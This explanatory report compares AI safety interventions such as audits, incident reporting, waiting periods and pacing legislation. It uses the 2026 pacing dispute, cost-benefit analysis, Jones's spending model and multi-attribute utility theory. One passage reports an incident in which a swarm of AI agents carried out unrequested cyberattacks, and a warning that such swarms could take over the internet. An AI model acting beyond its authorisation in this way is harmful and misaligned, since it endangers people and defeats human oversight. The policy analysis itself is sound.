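# Comparing AI Safety Interventions When Stakeholders Share No Measure of Success

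## Why the parties have no shared measure of success

AI safety interventions include laws, testing requirements, research programmes and companies' decisions to hold models back. Governments, companies and charitable funders cannot do everything at once, so they need some measure of success to compare interventions. Doctors who run a cancer trial usually choose their measure before the trial starts, such as how many patients in each group are alive after five years. People working on AI safety have no equivalent, because developers, regulators and the public want different things from the same rule, and the event that many of them most want to prevent has not happened and may never happen.

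Similar choices arise in many fields. Multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA) is a family of methods for making them by judging options against several goals at once. It uses a small set of specialized terms.

An intervention needs an actor as well as an action. In *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025) had laypeople read short stories about harm from AI-generated media and then name who should do what to prevent it. After the researchers merged duplicates and dropped ideas that no policy could carry out, 228 actor-action pairs remained. Nobody can score "test new models for dangerous abilities" without knowing who does the testing, because a company testing its own model and a government laboratory testing it would cost different people money and earn different amounts of trust.

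A stakeholder group is a set of people with a common interest in the decision, here mainly developers, regulators and the public. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts, who judged AI users and the general public most vulnerable to AI's risks, and developers and governing bodies most responsible for dealing with those risks. So the people who would pay for a safeguard are often not the people it protects.

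A goal is something a group wants from an intervention, such as preventing catastrophe or keeping small firms in the market. An attribute is the scale used to measure success at that goal. The attribute for preventing catastrophe might be the yearly probability of an event that kills more than a million people, and the attribute for keeping small firms in the market might be the dollars a new firm must spend to comply with a rule. The choice of scale alone can change how serious an outcome looks. A network of hijacked computers that did hundreds of billions of dollars of damage would be a disaster measured in dollars but might seem minor measured in deaths.

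An endpoint is the final outcome by which people judge whether an intervention worked. The word comes from medicine, where survival is an endpoint. A proxy measure is something measurable now that stands in for an outcome nobody can observe yet, as tumour shrinkage does for survival. In AI, the endpoint might be that no system ever causes mass death, and a proxy might be a model's score on a test of whether it will help a novice make a pathogen.

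Two groups that rank interventions differently may disagree about which outcomes count. A regulator, for example, may see no reason to weaken a rule for the sake of a company's share price. They may instead agree on which outcomes count but disagree about how much each one matters. Both may care about new medicines and about catastrophe, for instance, but accept different levels of catastrophic risk in exchange for the medicines. Or they may value the outcomes in the same way but expect the intervention to have different effects. Evidence can, in principle, settle a disagreement about effects, but it does little to resolve the other two.

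### The 2026 dispute over pacing

All of these disagreements appear in the 2026 argument over "pacing the frontier", or deliberately slowing the development of the most capable AI models. The phrase comes from *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July open letter signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing automated AI research, arguing that competitive pressure discourages every company and country from slowing down alone. Their stated goal was only to have the option of buying time for society to work on emerging risks, security and oversight. The Decoder, a news site, pointed out that the letter does not call for a stop or a pause, and that its signatories disagree with each other.

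In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI called on the AI companies to eliminate the risk that their rush to build ends in catastrophe. They thought coordinated pacing was probably the only way to do this.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, signed the employees' letter and then set out a plan. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) defined pacing as making sure that companies take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, with outside evaluators to confirm that they do. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlined possible legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on AI systems that build their own successors, and a brake on the frontier as a whole. According to Diario TI's *Amodei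 pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, the speed limit would begin as a wait of 60 to 90 days, during which a company could use a much more capable new model for safety work but not to advance the next frontier models. For the general brake, an agency would set capability thresholds, and regulators could stop models that crossed them without matching gains in safety. Amodei proposed no values for the thresholds.

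Safety is only one of Amodei's goals. In his essays, he also gives weight to medicine, science, reducing poverty, and keeping authoritarian states from building powerful AI first. He gives these as reasons for calling a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning a rule that ends up serving the large firms it is supposed to restrain. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in the Axios column *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, quoted the reasoning that the rules impose fixed costs big laboratories can absorb, and that they do not work for the many small custom models businesses use. In August Sacks had attacked an earlier version of the plan as a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for licences, and predicted that China would win if models had to wait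 in line for approval. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), an article friendly to Sacks, collects these remarks. His goals here are open entry for small firms and an American lead.

Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Casar says he wants to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. An earlier open letter, introduced by the Future of Life Institute in 2025, called for a ban on superintelligence only until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely. The letter has more than 50,000 signatories, according to the AI Safety Newsletter.

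OpenAI's founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman took another position. According to Portfolio's Hungarian report *Állami szabályozást és közös védőkorlátokat sürgetnek a vezető AI-cégek* (2026), they want shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, but they also want commercial and national competition to continue because they see it as a counterweight to concentrated power.

The parties disagree partly about which outcomes count. Altman and Brockman list power concentration, and Sacks lists the fate of small model builders, but Casar mentions neither in his one-line case for a ban. Foreign governments add outcomes of their own. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Chinese newspaper Global Times treated Amodei's September plan as an attempt to shut China out of the global governance of AI, a harm that Americans hardly raise in their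 arguments. He also reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown by saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

It is harder to tell how the parties weigh these outcomes, because few of them say. Amodei and Casar both want humans to keep control, but Amodei would accept some remaining risk for the sake of the benefits, while Casar would give up whatever superintelligence might bring. Sacks, too, has called loss of control and mass unemployment "legitimate things to worry about", so his disagreement with Amodei cannot be only about which outcomes matter. The American public seems to lean towards caution. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, cites polling in which four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development, and 67 per cent think AI is advancing too quickly against 2 per cent who think it too slow. This polling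 gives a policymaker only limited information about weights, because a respondent who would accept a 60-day delay and one who would accept a permanent ban can give the same answer.

The remaining disagreement is about effects. Sacks expects Amodei's rules to crush small builders, but Diario TI reports that Amodei would apply the law only to frontier companies. If that exemption held, most of the fixed-cost objection would no longer apply, and Sacks would need to argue that the exemption would erode or rely on the argument about China. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts Amodei's aims but doubts the proposed mechanisms. He worries that a company could write a risk report that satisfies the law while hiding what matters, and that nobody has explained how to make such reports constrain what companies do.

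thezvi also asks for something that would help to pull the disagreements apart. Amodei's "infeasible" is a forecast, and "undesirable" is mostly a value judgement. Would Amodei want an indefinite pause if every relevant party, China included, joined it? If yes, the difference with those who want a ban is largely about whether such an agreement could hold, and better methods of verification might narrow it. If no, then no progress on verification would bring the two sides together.

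### Why waiting for results will not settle it

Even the disagreement over effects is hard to settle by adopting a rule and watching what happens. The rule is meant to prevent a catastrophe, and a year without one looks much the same whether the rule worked, failed or was never needed.

A year without a catastrophe is weak evidence that a safety rule works, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a country adopts a waiting period for new models. One observer puts the yearly risk of catastrophe without the rule at 10 per cent, and thinks the rule is equally likely to halve that risk or do nothing. The chance of a quiet year is 95 per cent if the rule works and 90 per cent if it does not. By Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, one quiet year should raise the observer's confidence in the rule from 50 per cent to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90), or about 51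 per cent. Ten quiet years would raise it to about 63 per cent, but by then the rule would apply to quite different models. For an observer who starts with the same even odds but puts the yearly risk at one in a thousand, a quiet year raises confidence by only about a hundredth of a percentage point. A catastrophe would also be evidence about the rule, but it would come too late to be of much use.

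People interpret quiet years according to what they already believed. A column in The Blaze, *America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (2026), recalls that in 2019 OpenAI, where Amodei was then research director, withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2. Since GPT-2 "didn't destroy civilization", the columnist counts the episode against Amodei's later warnings. But by the column's own account, the concerns at the time were fake news, impersonation and spam, so the columnist is judging the decision by a different outcome. The absence of disaster could also mean that the delay helped, by giving other people time to prepare. The column reasonably asks for evidence before each new restriction, and counting every quiet year as a success for caution would be no better than the columnist's reasoning.

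Near misses are more informative. In a September essay, Amodei relies on an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, and warns that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm might be able to take over the internet. He concedes that the incident is easy to dismiss because no one was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Predicting a takeover from that incident requires a judgement about how misbehaviour scales with ability, which is what the parties dispute. Counting incidents is also unreliable, because Amodei's outline would require companies to report serious ones, and the count could go up simply because companies had started reporting.

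Research is also unlikely to supply an agreed answer soon. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, thought that a mature understanding of AI risks could easily take decades, and that regulating too early and moving too slowly both have real downsides. He suggested that companies publish rough safety commitments early and keep revising them, and that critics track how often the companies revise and whether they resolve the open questions they list. This would give much faster feedback, but on the companies' diligence, which is another proxy.

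Because the endpoint can't be measured directly, each group uses a proxy that suits its own concerns. OpenAI has published the perplexity of its base models over time and, according to thezvi's *AI #197*, suggested it as a metric for pacing. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were picking among ten equally likely ones, and lower is better. It can help show how quickly models are improving but not whether they are safe, so it works as a safety measure only for someone who already believes that speed is the main danger. Anthropic, according to Diario TI, has found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems, a figure that could reflect a thorough search or poor security. Sacks looks at compliance costs and time in the queue. The signatories of the 2025 prohibition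 letter would look for scientific consensus and public support, both of which can be wrong about whether a system is safe. Even estimates of the risk itself, such as those in the survey by Saeri and colleagues, summarise what experts believe and are not observed frequencies.

A rule that slowed frontier AI development by three months could therefore succeed on one group's proxy and fail on another's, and no later event would show whose proxy was the better guide. Anyone comparing interventions across these groups must first answer three questions. What should they measure, given that they cannot observe the endpoint? How should they weigh a gain on one measure against a loss on another, such as a lower chance of catastrophe against a delayed cure for a disease? And whose weights should they use? In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) put a version of the last question to Amodei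 in September, asking whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself when the man proposing the slowdown runs the company currently winning the race.

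## Comparing interventions by one number

The most direct way to compare interventions is to convert all their effects into one unit, usually money, and rank the totals. The main argument for this is consistency. Suppose, for illustration, that a government spends $50 million on aviation rules for each life they save, and turns down road repairs that would save lives at $2 million each. Moving $50 million from aviation to roads would lose one life and save 25, but nobody would notice this without putting both programmes on the same scale. A government considering AI testing also has to compare it with vaccine stockpiles and flood barriers, which draw on the same budget. Calculating a total also requires analysts to write down their assumptions, so critics can change one and see whether the answer changes.

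### Cost-benefit and cost-effectiveness analysis

Cost-benefit analysis measures every effect in money. The UK government's *The Green Book* (2026), the Treasury's manual for civil servants who appraise spending and regulation, sets out a typical procedure. Analysts describe what would happen without the intervention, so that they do not credit it with changes that would have happened anyway. They list the costs and benefits to households and companies as well as to the government, and price each one. They start from market prices where these exist. Otherwise they infer a value from people's behaviour, such as the extra that buyers pay for a house near a park, or ask people what they would pay.

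Next, analysts discount later effects, because people generally prefer benefits sooner. British analysts use a rate of 3.5 per cent a year for the first 30 years, so £1,000 of benefit five years from now counts as £842. For effects on life and health they use 1.5 per cent. The net present value is total benefits minus total costs, and the benefit-cost ratio is total benefits divided by total costs. On these figures alone, an intervention is worthwhile if its net present value is above zero, which is the same as a benefit-cost ratio above one.

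Analysts include deaths by putting a dollar value on small changes in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life, and US agencies use a figure of about $10 million.

Cost-effectiveness analysis compares options without putting a monetary value on their main benefit. Analysts choose one outcome, estimate how much of it each option delivers, and compare that with the cost. Suppose the outcome is a reduction in the probability of an AI catastrophe. A measure that costs $1 billion and cuts the probability by 0.01 percentage points costs $100 billion per point. Another that costs $300 million and cuts it by 0.002 points costs $150 billion per point, so the first measure is more cost-effective despite its higher total cost. The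 British government typically appraises defence proposals this way because it cannot easily put a monetary value on peace. The method does not show whether either measure is worth buying. It also leaves out every benefit or harm except the chosen outcome and the costs, so the ranking would be the same if the first measure also left a few companies with far more political power.

Cost-benefit analysis needs one more figure, a price for the catastrophe. Suppose analysts value the loss at $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's output. Cutting its probability by 0.01 percentage points is then worth $10 billion, ten times the measure's $1 billion cost. If the cut is 20 times smaller, it is worth $0.5 billion and the measure fails the cost-benefit test. The verdict changes at a cut of 0.001 points, or one chance in 100,000, which the Treasury would call the switching value. Nobody can measure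 a change that small from past AI catastrophes, because there is no record of any. Two people who disagree only about how well the measure works can therefore reach opposite verdicts, and the calculation will not show which of them is right.

People can also dispute the dollar value assigned to the catastrophe. Someone who values the loss at $5 trillion would reject the measure even with the larger cut in risk. But valuing it at $10 million for each of the 340 million people in the United States gives $3,400 trillion, which makes even the smaller cut worth $17 billion, enough to justify the measure.

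### An estimate for AI's existential risk

The best-known attempt to apply this reasoning to AI is *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025). It starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 per cent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 per cent. Many experts put the risk from AI at least that high. At $10 million per statistical life, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head.

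In Jones's model, a typical person divides income between consumption and safety spending for ten years. At the end of that period a catastrophe that kills everyone either happens or does not, and spending more makes it less likely. The person should keep adding to safety until another dollar does as much good in consumption. From this Jones derives a formula:

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

Here s is the share of income that goes to safety, δ is the risk, v is the value of the person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption, and η is the percentage by which the risk falls when safety spending rises by 1 per cent. With η at 0.01, a risk of 1 per cent and a life worth 180 years of consumption, the formula gives an s of about 1.8 per cent of GDP.

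Jones regards those inputs as cautious. In the full model, spending can affect only half the risk, and a full year's GDP would remove half of that half. The best yearly spending is then 15.8 per cent of GDP, which lowers the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. The table shows how the answer changes when Jones varies one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Baseline | Changed to | Best yearly spending, share of GDP (baseline 15.8%) |
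|---|---|---|---|
| Risk if nobody spends anything | 1% | 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Share of the risk that money can remove | 50% | 20% | 5.9% |
| Part of the removable risk that one year's GDP would eliminate | 50% | 20% | 7.2% |
| Value of a statistical life | $10 million | $5 million | 8.3% |
| Years until the risk arrives | 10 | 20 | 10.2% |
| Future people who count | none | as many as are alive today | 29.5% |

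Jones then ran the model ten million times with inputs drawn at random from wide ranges. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was at least 1 per cent of GDP in 65 per cent of the runs and zero in 33 per cent. One per cent of GDP is more than $310 billion a year. Jones told Gilson (2026) that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now".

The zeros come from runs in which the risk is tiny or money does little to reduce it. At the baseline, removing all the removable risk would be worth 60 per cent of a year's GDP. Jones multiplies that by the effectiveness of spending (one half) and the number of years (ten) to get 3. Spending is worthwhile whenever the result is above 1. If spending were a fifth as effective, the result would be 0.6 and the best policy would be to spend nothing.

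Effectiveness is also the input with the least evidence. According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the hazard, which is the monthly chance of a catastrophe given that none has happened yet. Jones let effectiveness range evenly from 0 to 99 per cent, so the 8.1 per cent average partly reflects that choice of range. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) examines who should pay for the computing power that safety research needs, and when. In its model, safety knowledge lowers the hazard, but the numerical results describe a conditional scenario built from judgements about risk and are not estimates of the probability of a catastrophe.

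Even if Jones's figures are right, they give a total budget and do not help a government choose between interventions, because a single effectiveness figure covers testing, research and regulation. Lashkari points out in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* that most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect AI development itself, so it is hard to treat safety as a separate item of spending. The main drawback of Amodei's proposed waiting period, for example, would be later medicines and slower growth, which do not appear in a safety budget.

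Disagreements about values can change the answer just as much. In slides from November, Jones (2025) asked what risk of killing everyone society should accept in return for AI that raises economic growth to 10 per cent a year. The acceptable risk depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, society should accept a 33 per cent risk. If the value of extra consumption falls faster than that, the limit drops to 2 per cent or less, because the added consumption is worth too little to justify more risk. But if AI also halved death rates, the limit would be about 25 per cent even in this second case.

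*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) uses a different model. Assuming economic growth of 30 per cent a year, it finds that society should develop transformative AI only if the immediate risk of extinction is below 0.28 per cent. If nobody could stop the technology, the paper estimates that even a 1 per cent risk would justify giving up at least 10 per cent of consumption every year to remove it. A developer and a regulator could therefore accept the same forecast of risk and growth and still disagree about whether to go ahead.

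The economist Judith Chevalier questioned the price that Jones puts on extinction. Multiplying the value of one life by the number of people assumes that the loss of everyone is only the sum of individual losses. *Existential AI risk* (Chevalier, 2025) compares Jones's figure with what the United States actually pays to avoid asteroid strikes. By Chevalier's rough estimate, about $3 billion of spending cut the chance of an asteroid wiping out the US population over ten years by 1.2 in 100,000. That is about $0.75 million per American life, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones uses for a life ten years from now.

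Chevalier suggests that people may mind extinction less than the sum of individual deaths, or may find tiny probabilities hard to judge. Free-riding could also explain low spending, since a country that deflects an asteroid protects everyone and can recover little of the cost. Chevalier expects free-riding to be worse with AI, because other countries could profit by racing ahead while one holds back.

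### The UK Treasury's rule

The British government requires a single measure of this kind, but only at one stage of a decision. Its analysts draw up a longlist of options, narrow it to about five, and then appraise those in detail. Under the 2026 Green Book, they may use multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA) on the longlist, with expert help and a set procedure for weighting the criteria. For the shortlist, they must use cost-benefit or cost-effectiveness analysis. *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, last updated in May 2024, states that MCDA is no substitute for cost-benefit analysis at the shortlist stage. The 2026 Green Book keeps this rule and still refers analysts to supplementary guidance on MCDA.

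However, HM Treasury's *New Green Book to ensure that investment in all parts of the UK given a fair hearing* warned against treating the benefit-cost ratio as a "crude pass/fail test". An option with a ratio below one can still be good value if it has large benefits that nobody can price. Analysts can work out how much those benefits would have to be worth for the option to break even, then judge whether that is believable. In the example above, the measure with the smaller effect breaks even if the catastrophe would be a loss of $200 trillion, a figure ministers can debate directly.

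The Treasury also restricts these ratios to options that serve the same objectives. According to its *Green Book Review 2025 one year on*, it does not allocate money by ranking the ratios of projects with different objectives. This matters for AI because ministers set the objectives before the analysis begins, and the parties to the pacing dispute have not agreed on any. A government that had already decided to test frontier models could use cost-benefit analysis to choose between three ways of testing them. Under its own rules, it could not use the ratios to choose between Sacks's goal of open entry for small firms and Casar's goal of a permanent ban.

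The Green Book's scope is also a problem, because British appraisals normally count only effects on UK residents and the standard period for regulations is ten years. A rule that reduced the risk of a worldwide catastrophe in 15 years' time could easily score badly for reasons that have little to do with its merits.

### The objection to pricing everything

Danielson (2009), in *Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis for Complex Public Decisions*, calls the British position on MCDA "wise but cautious" and would like governments to use the method more widely. Danielson argues that a single total conceals the value judgements behind it, and that many things governments care about, such as fairness and public trust, have no agreed price. Analysts tend to leave these out or deal with them separately, which biases decisions towards whatever is easy to measure. Jones's model, for example, counts only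 deaths, so it would assign no value to preventing mass unemployment or a dictatorship, both of which Lashkari would count as possible catastrophes.

Adding up what people would pay also gives more influence to people with more money. Chevalier notes that estimates of the value of a statistical life are about half as large in Europe as in the United States, in line with incomes. Without a correction, a rule that saved one American would count for as much as a rule that saved two Europeans. The Green Book's correction for income differences within Britain counts a pound that goes to a group on half the median income as about £2.46. The size of the correction is also a value judgement, and the Treasury requires analysts to show the figures with and without the correction.

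Some critics reject cost-benefit analysis altogether. According to The American Prospect's *Choice Cuts*, Frank Ackerman and Lisa Heinzerling consider it rigged and illogical. Steven Kelman, whose critique prompted the replies in *Defending Cost-Benefit Analysis*, argued that some actions are right even when their costs exceed their benefits, and that people should not try to put dollar values on things that aren't sold in markets.

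The economist Kerry Smith answered Ackerman and Heinzerling that "there is no escaping the tradeoffs implicit in each choice". A government that delays new models by 60 days accepts that some patients will get a cure later, while one that refuses to delay them accepts whatever extra risk comes with speed. Declining to put a price on these outcomes does not avoid the trade-off. The Treasury makes a similar point about safety rules, saying that analysts who leave the risk of death out of their calculations are in effect valuing human safety at zero. James DeLong, replying to Kelman, argued that the method does not commit its users to any particular moral theory.

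It does not necessarily favour the less cautious side either. Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that standard cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more spending on catastrophic risk than governments do now. They think it is a better guide for a democracy than arguments based on the vast number of people who might live in the future, because those arguments would demand extreme sacrifices from people alive today.

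Every choice involves a trade-off, as Smith says, but analysts cannot infer the price from the choice alone. A minister who turns down the $1 billion measure may think it would cut the risk by 0.01 points and value the catastrophe at less than $10 trillion. Another minister may value the catastrophe at $100 trillion and turn the measure down because the cut looks 20 times smaller. Both vote the same way, but new evidence about the measure could change the second minister's mind and would probably not change the first's. When a legislature votes, the implied price may be a compromise that no member holds. To find out where people disagree, analysts have to ask each group separately what effects it expects and what it would give up to get them.

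## Scoring interventions against several goals

Multi-attribute utility theory (MAUT) separates what an intervention would do from what people would give up for it. Analysts describe the effects of each intervention, ask a group how much it values each kind of effect, and combine the answers into one score per intervention. Other methods of multi-criteria decision analysis (MCDA) also produce scores, but MAUT starts from stated assumptions about people's preferences, including their preferences about risks, and proves which formula follows from them, so someone who distrusts a score can look for an assumption that doesn't hold.

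Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa gave the first complete account of the theory in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976). Their preface describes the subject as individual decision making, so a score belongs to one person, or to a group that can give a single set of answers. When several groups matter, analysts can score the options separately for each. Keeney's *Preference Models of Environmental Impact* (1976) describes an early study that did this for nuclear power stations on the New England coast. The study used separate preferences for environmentalists, electricity companies, regulators and local people, and relied on individuals who knew each group's interests.

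### From goals to scores

Scoring starts with a list of goals. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), written mainly for British officials, advises that a goal should describe what people need and leave open how to achieve it. "Hire more safety staff" fails this test because hiring is a way to prevent harm. If it were on the list, a company that prevented the same harm with better software would lose marks. Asking why people want an item usually reveals the goal behind it.

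Each goal then needs an attribute with a worst and a best level. For development speed, the attribute might be the number of days by which a rule delays a typical new model. Analysts next fill in a table of each intervention's level on each attribute. The Government Analysis Function wants these entries to come from evidence, or from subject experts where there is none, and not from the people whose preferences the analysis will use. There is often little evidence about the effects of AI interventions.

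Analysts can't add days of delay to numbers of injuries, so they convert the levels on every attribute into values between 0 and 100. They commonly give 0 to the worst option on an attribute and 100 to the best. Suppose voluntary safety policies cause no delay, incident reporting causes 18 days, outside audits 54 and a waiting period 90. If every day matters equally, their speed scores are 100, 80, 40 and 0.

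But some days of delay may matter more than others, so analysts ask which delay lies halfway in value between none and 90 days. A developer who fears losing its lead in the first few weeks might answer 30 days instead of 45. Thirty days then scores 50, and with straight lines between the known points, the score for audits falls from 40 to 30. Analysts can fill in the rest of the curve with more halfway questions. If an attribute has no natural scale, people can rate the options directly from 0 to 100, but such ratings mix how well an option performs with how much the raters want that performance.

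The last ingredient is a set of swing weights. A swing weight is the value a group gives to moving from the worst to the best available level on one attribute, relative to the others. Getting reliable weights out of a group takes careful questioning, but the arithmetic that follows is short:

V = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

Here v₁ is the option's score on goal 1, w₁ is the weight of that goal, and the weights add up to 1. Olabanjo and Honenberger (2026) used this weighted sum as one of five methods to rank ten AI diagnostic tools for a medical institution, in simulated scenarios where the goals were accuracy, fairness, transparency and cost.

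### Four interventions and three groups

An example with invented figures shows how the formula works. A government is considering four interventions:

- Outside audits, in which independent evaluators inspect companies' models and safety practices.
- Incident reporting, in which companies must tell a regulator about serious failures.
- A mandatory waiting period before a company can use or release a much more capable model.
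- Voluntary safety policies, which companies write and enforce themselves.

The goals are to prevent catastrophe, prevent everyday harm such as fraud and bad medical advice, and keep development fast. All the scores are illustrative.

| Intervention | Preventing catastrophe | Preventing everyday harm | Development speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | 60 | 60 | 40 |
| Incident reporting | 20 | 100 | 80 |
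| Mandatory waiting period | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Voluntary safety policies | 0 | 20 | 100 |

One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one. No option here dominates another, so the choice depends on the weights. The developers care most about speed, the regulators care equally about the two kinds of harm, and a citizens' panel, representing the public, cares mostly about catastrophe.

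| Group | Weights (catastrophe, everyday harm, speed) | Outside audits | Incident reporting | Mandatory waiting period | Voluntary safety policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 0.3, 0.2, 0.5 | 50 | 66 | 30 | 54 |
| Regulators | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 56 | 64 | 40 | 28 |
| Citizens' panel | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 58 | 42 | 70 | 14 |

For example, the developers' total for audits is 0.3 × 60 + 0.2 × 60 + 0.5 × 40 = 50. Developers and regulators both put incident reporting first, but 40 of the developers' 66 points come from speed, while 40 of the regulators' 64 come from preventing everyday harm. A change that made reporting slower would reduce support much more among developers than among regulators. The panel prefers the waiting period, which gets all 70 of its points from preventing catastrophe.

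Only differences between totals are meaningful. The waiting period scores 0 for everyday harm because it is the worst of the four on that goal, but it might still prevent some harm. For regulators, the gap between audits and the waiting period (16 points) is twice the gap between reporting and audits (8 points). Totals of 70 for the waiting period and 14 for voluntary policies do not mean that the panel finds the waiting period five times as good.

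The example simplifies the real dispute by giving all three groups the same scores. Sacks and Amodei disagree about what rules would do to small firms, so a faithful analysis would need a separate table for each. The example also leaves out the cost of each measure. The Government Analysis Function recommends estimating money costs separately and comparing them with the total benefit at the end.

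Small changes in the scores can also change the ranking. If audits scored 50 for speed instead of 40, their total for developers would rise from 50 to 55, putting them ahead of voluntary policies. Analysts usually finish by varying the scores and weights to see which parts of the ranking stay the same.

### The condition for adding

The weighted sum is valid only if the trade-off between any two attributes does not depend on the level of a third, a condition decision analysts call mutual preferential independence. The panel's weights imply that one point on everyday harm is worth two points on speed. The formula describes the panel's preferences correctly only if the panel would accept that rate whether the score for preventing catastrophe is 0 or 100.

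Preferences that fixed weights cannot describe are easy to find. Abbas (2010) gives the example of wealth and air in *Constructing Multiattribute Utility Functions for Decision Analysis*. The amount of money that would make up for losing some air depends on how much air a person has left.

*Multi-criteria analysis*, a British government manual no longer in use, suggests testing whether people can score the options on one goal without knowing the options' scores on the others. Someone judging a trifle by its jelly and custard probably cannot, because the proportions matter. In a workshop, the warning sign is a participant who refuses to answer and says "it depends". The Government Analysis Function tells facilitators not to ignore this. They can often fix the problem by redefining the goals, which is usually easier than using a more complicated formula.

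### Choices under risk

The examples so far give each intervention one definite result on each goal. In practice, results are uncertain. A waiting period might prevent a catastrophe or only postpone it, and scoring it by its average result can mislead. Keeney compares an option that kills half the fish in a stream with one that has an equal chance of killing all of them or none. The average loss is the same, but most people would prefer the certain loss of half.

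Multi-attribute utility theory (MAUT) replaces values with utilities, which people reveal through choices between gambles. Suppose that killing no fish has a utility of 1 and killing all of them has a utility of 0. An analyst asks someone to compare losing half the fish for certain with a gamble that either saves them all or kills them all, and to say what chance of saving them would make the two options equally good. If the answer is 70 per cent, then losing half has a utility of 0.7. A gamble with a 50 per cent chance of saving every fish has an expected utility of 0.5, so MAUT ranks the sure loss higher, as that person would. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that anyone whose choices between gambles satisfy a few consistency rules should choose the option with the highest expected utility.

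Asking about every combination of levels on every goal would take far too long. The main theorems of MAUT show when analysts can ask about one goal at a time. Keeney (1975), in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, states such a theorem for three or more goals. It requires one goal, say preventing catastrophe, to satisfy two conditions:

- **Preferential independence:** the trade-off between this goal and any other goal does not depend on the levels of the remaining goals.
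- **Utility independence:** preferences between gambles on this goal alone do not depend on the levels of the other goals.

If both hold, the group's utility function is either additive or multiplicative. The additive form is the weighted sum again, with utilities in place of values. The multiplicative form is:

1 + kU = (1 + kk₁u₁)(1 + kk₂u₂) … (1 + kkₙuₙ)

Here u₁ is the utility, from 0 to 1, of the level reached on goal 1. The constant k₁ is the utility of an outcome with goal 1 at its best level and every other goal at its worst. The constant k, without a subscript, measures how the goals interact. The other constants determine its value, because U must equal 1 when every goal is at its best level.

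The sum of k₁, k₂ and the rest determines which form applies. If they add up to 1, the total value is the sum of the values from each goal, and the additive form is right. If they add up to less than 1, k is positive, and some of the value appears only when several goals succeed together. If they add up to more than 1, k is negative, and success on one goal makes success on another matter less.

The trade-off condition is not enough to choose between the additive and multiplicative forms, because both satisfy it. Adding utilities under risk requires the stronger condition that people care only about the odds on each goal separately. Suppose that in one gamble, a coin toss decides whether two goals both succeed or both fail, and in another, it decides which goal succeeds while the other fails. Each goal has a 50 per cent chance in both gambles, so anyone whose utilities add must be indifferent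 between them. Someone who values each goal more when the other is also achieved will prefer the first gamble, and someone who wants to be sure of achieving at least one goal will prefer the second.

Keeney notes that the multiplicative and additive forms need the same answers from people, a utility curve and a constant for each goal. The more flexible multilinear form gives every combination of goals its own constant. Keeney describes a study in which Yntema and Klem used this form to model how twenty US Air Force pilots judged the safety of landings that differed in cloud ceiling, visibility and remaining fuel. They then showed each pilot forty pairs of landings, compared the pilot's choices with those the formula implied, and found the match satisfactory. These pilots had landed in many conditions, whereas nobody has experience of AI catastrophes to draw on, so a similar test for AI would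 show less about whether people's answers are well informed.

### Goals that are worth little apart

Suppose a citizen cares about how safe advanced AI models are (a) and how widely people can use them (b), both on scales from 0 to 1. A safe model that nobody may use is worth little to this person, and so is a popular model that is dangerous. Their utility is:

U = 0.3a + 0.2b + 0.5ab

This is the multiplicative form for two goals, with k at about 8.3. The last term accounts for half of the maximum utility and is zero unless both goals make some progress. A moderate policy that reaches 0.5 on both goals has a utility of 0.15 + 0.10 + 0.125 = 0.375. A strict policy that makes models completely safe but completely unavailable has a utility of 0.30, so the citizen prefers the moderate policy.

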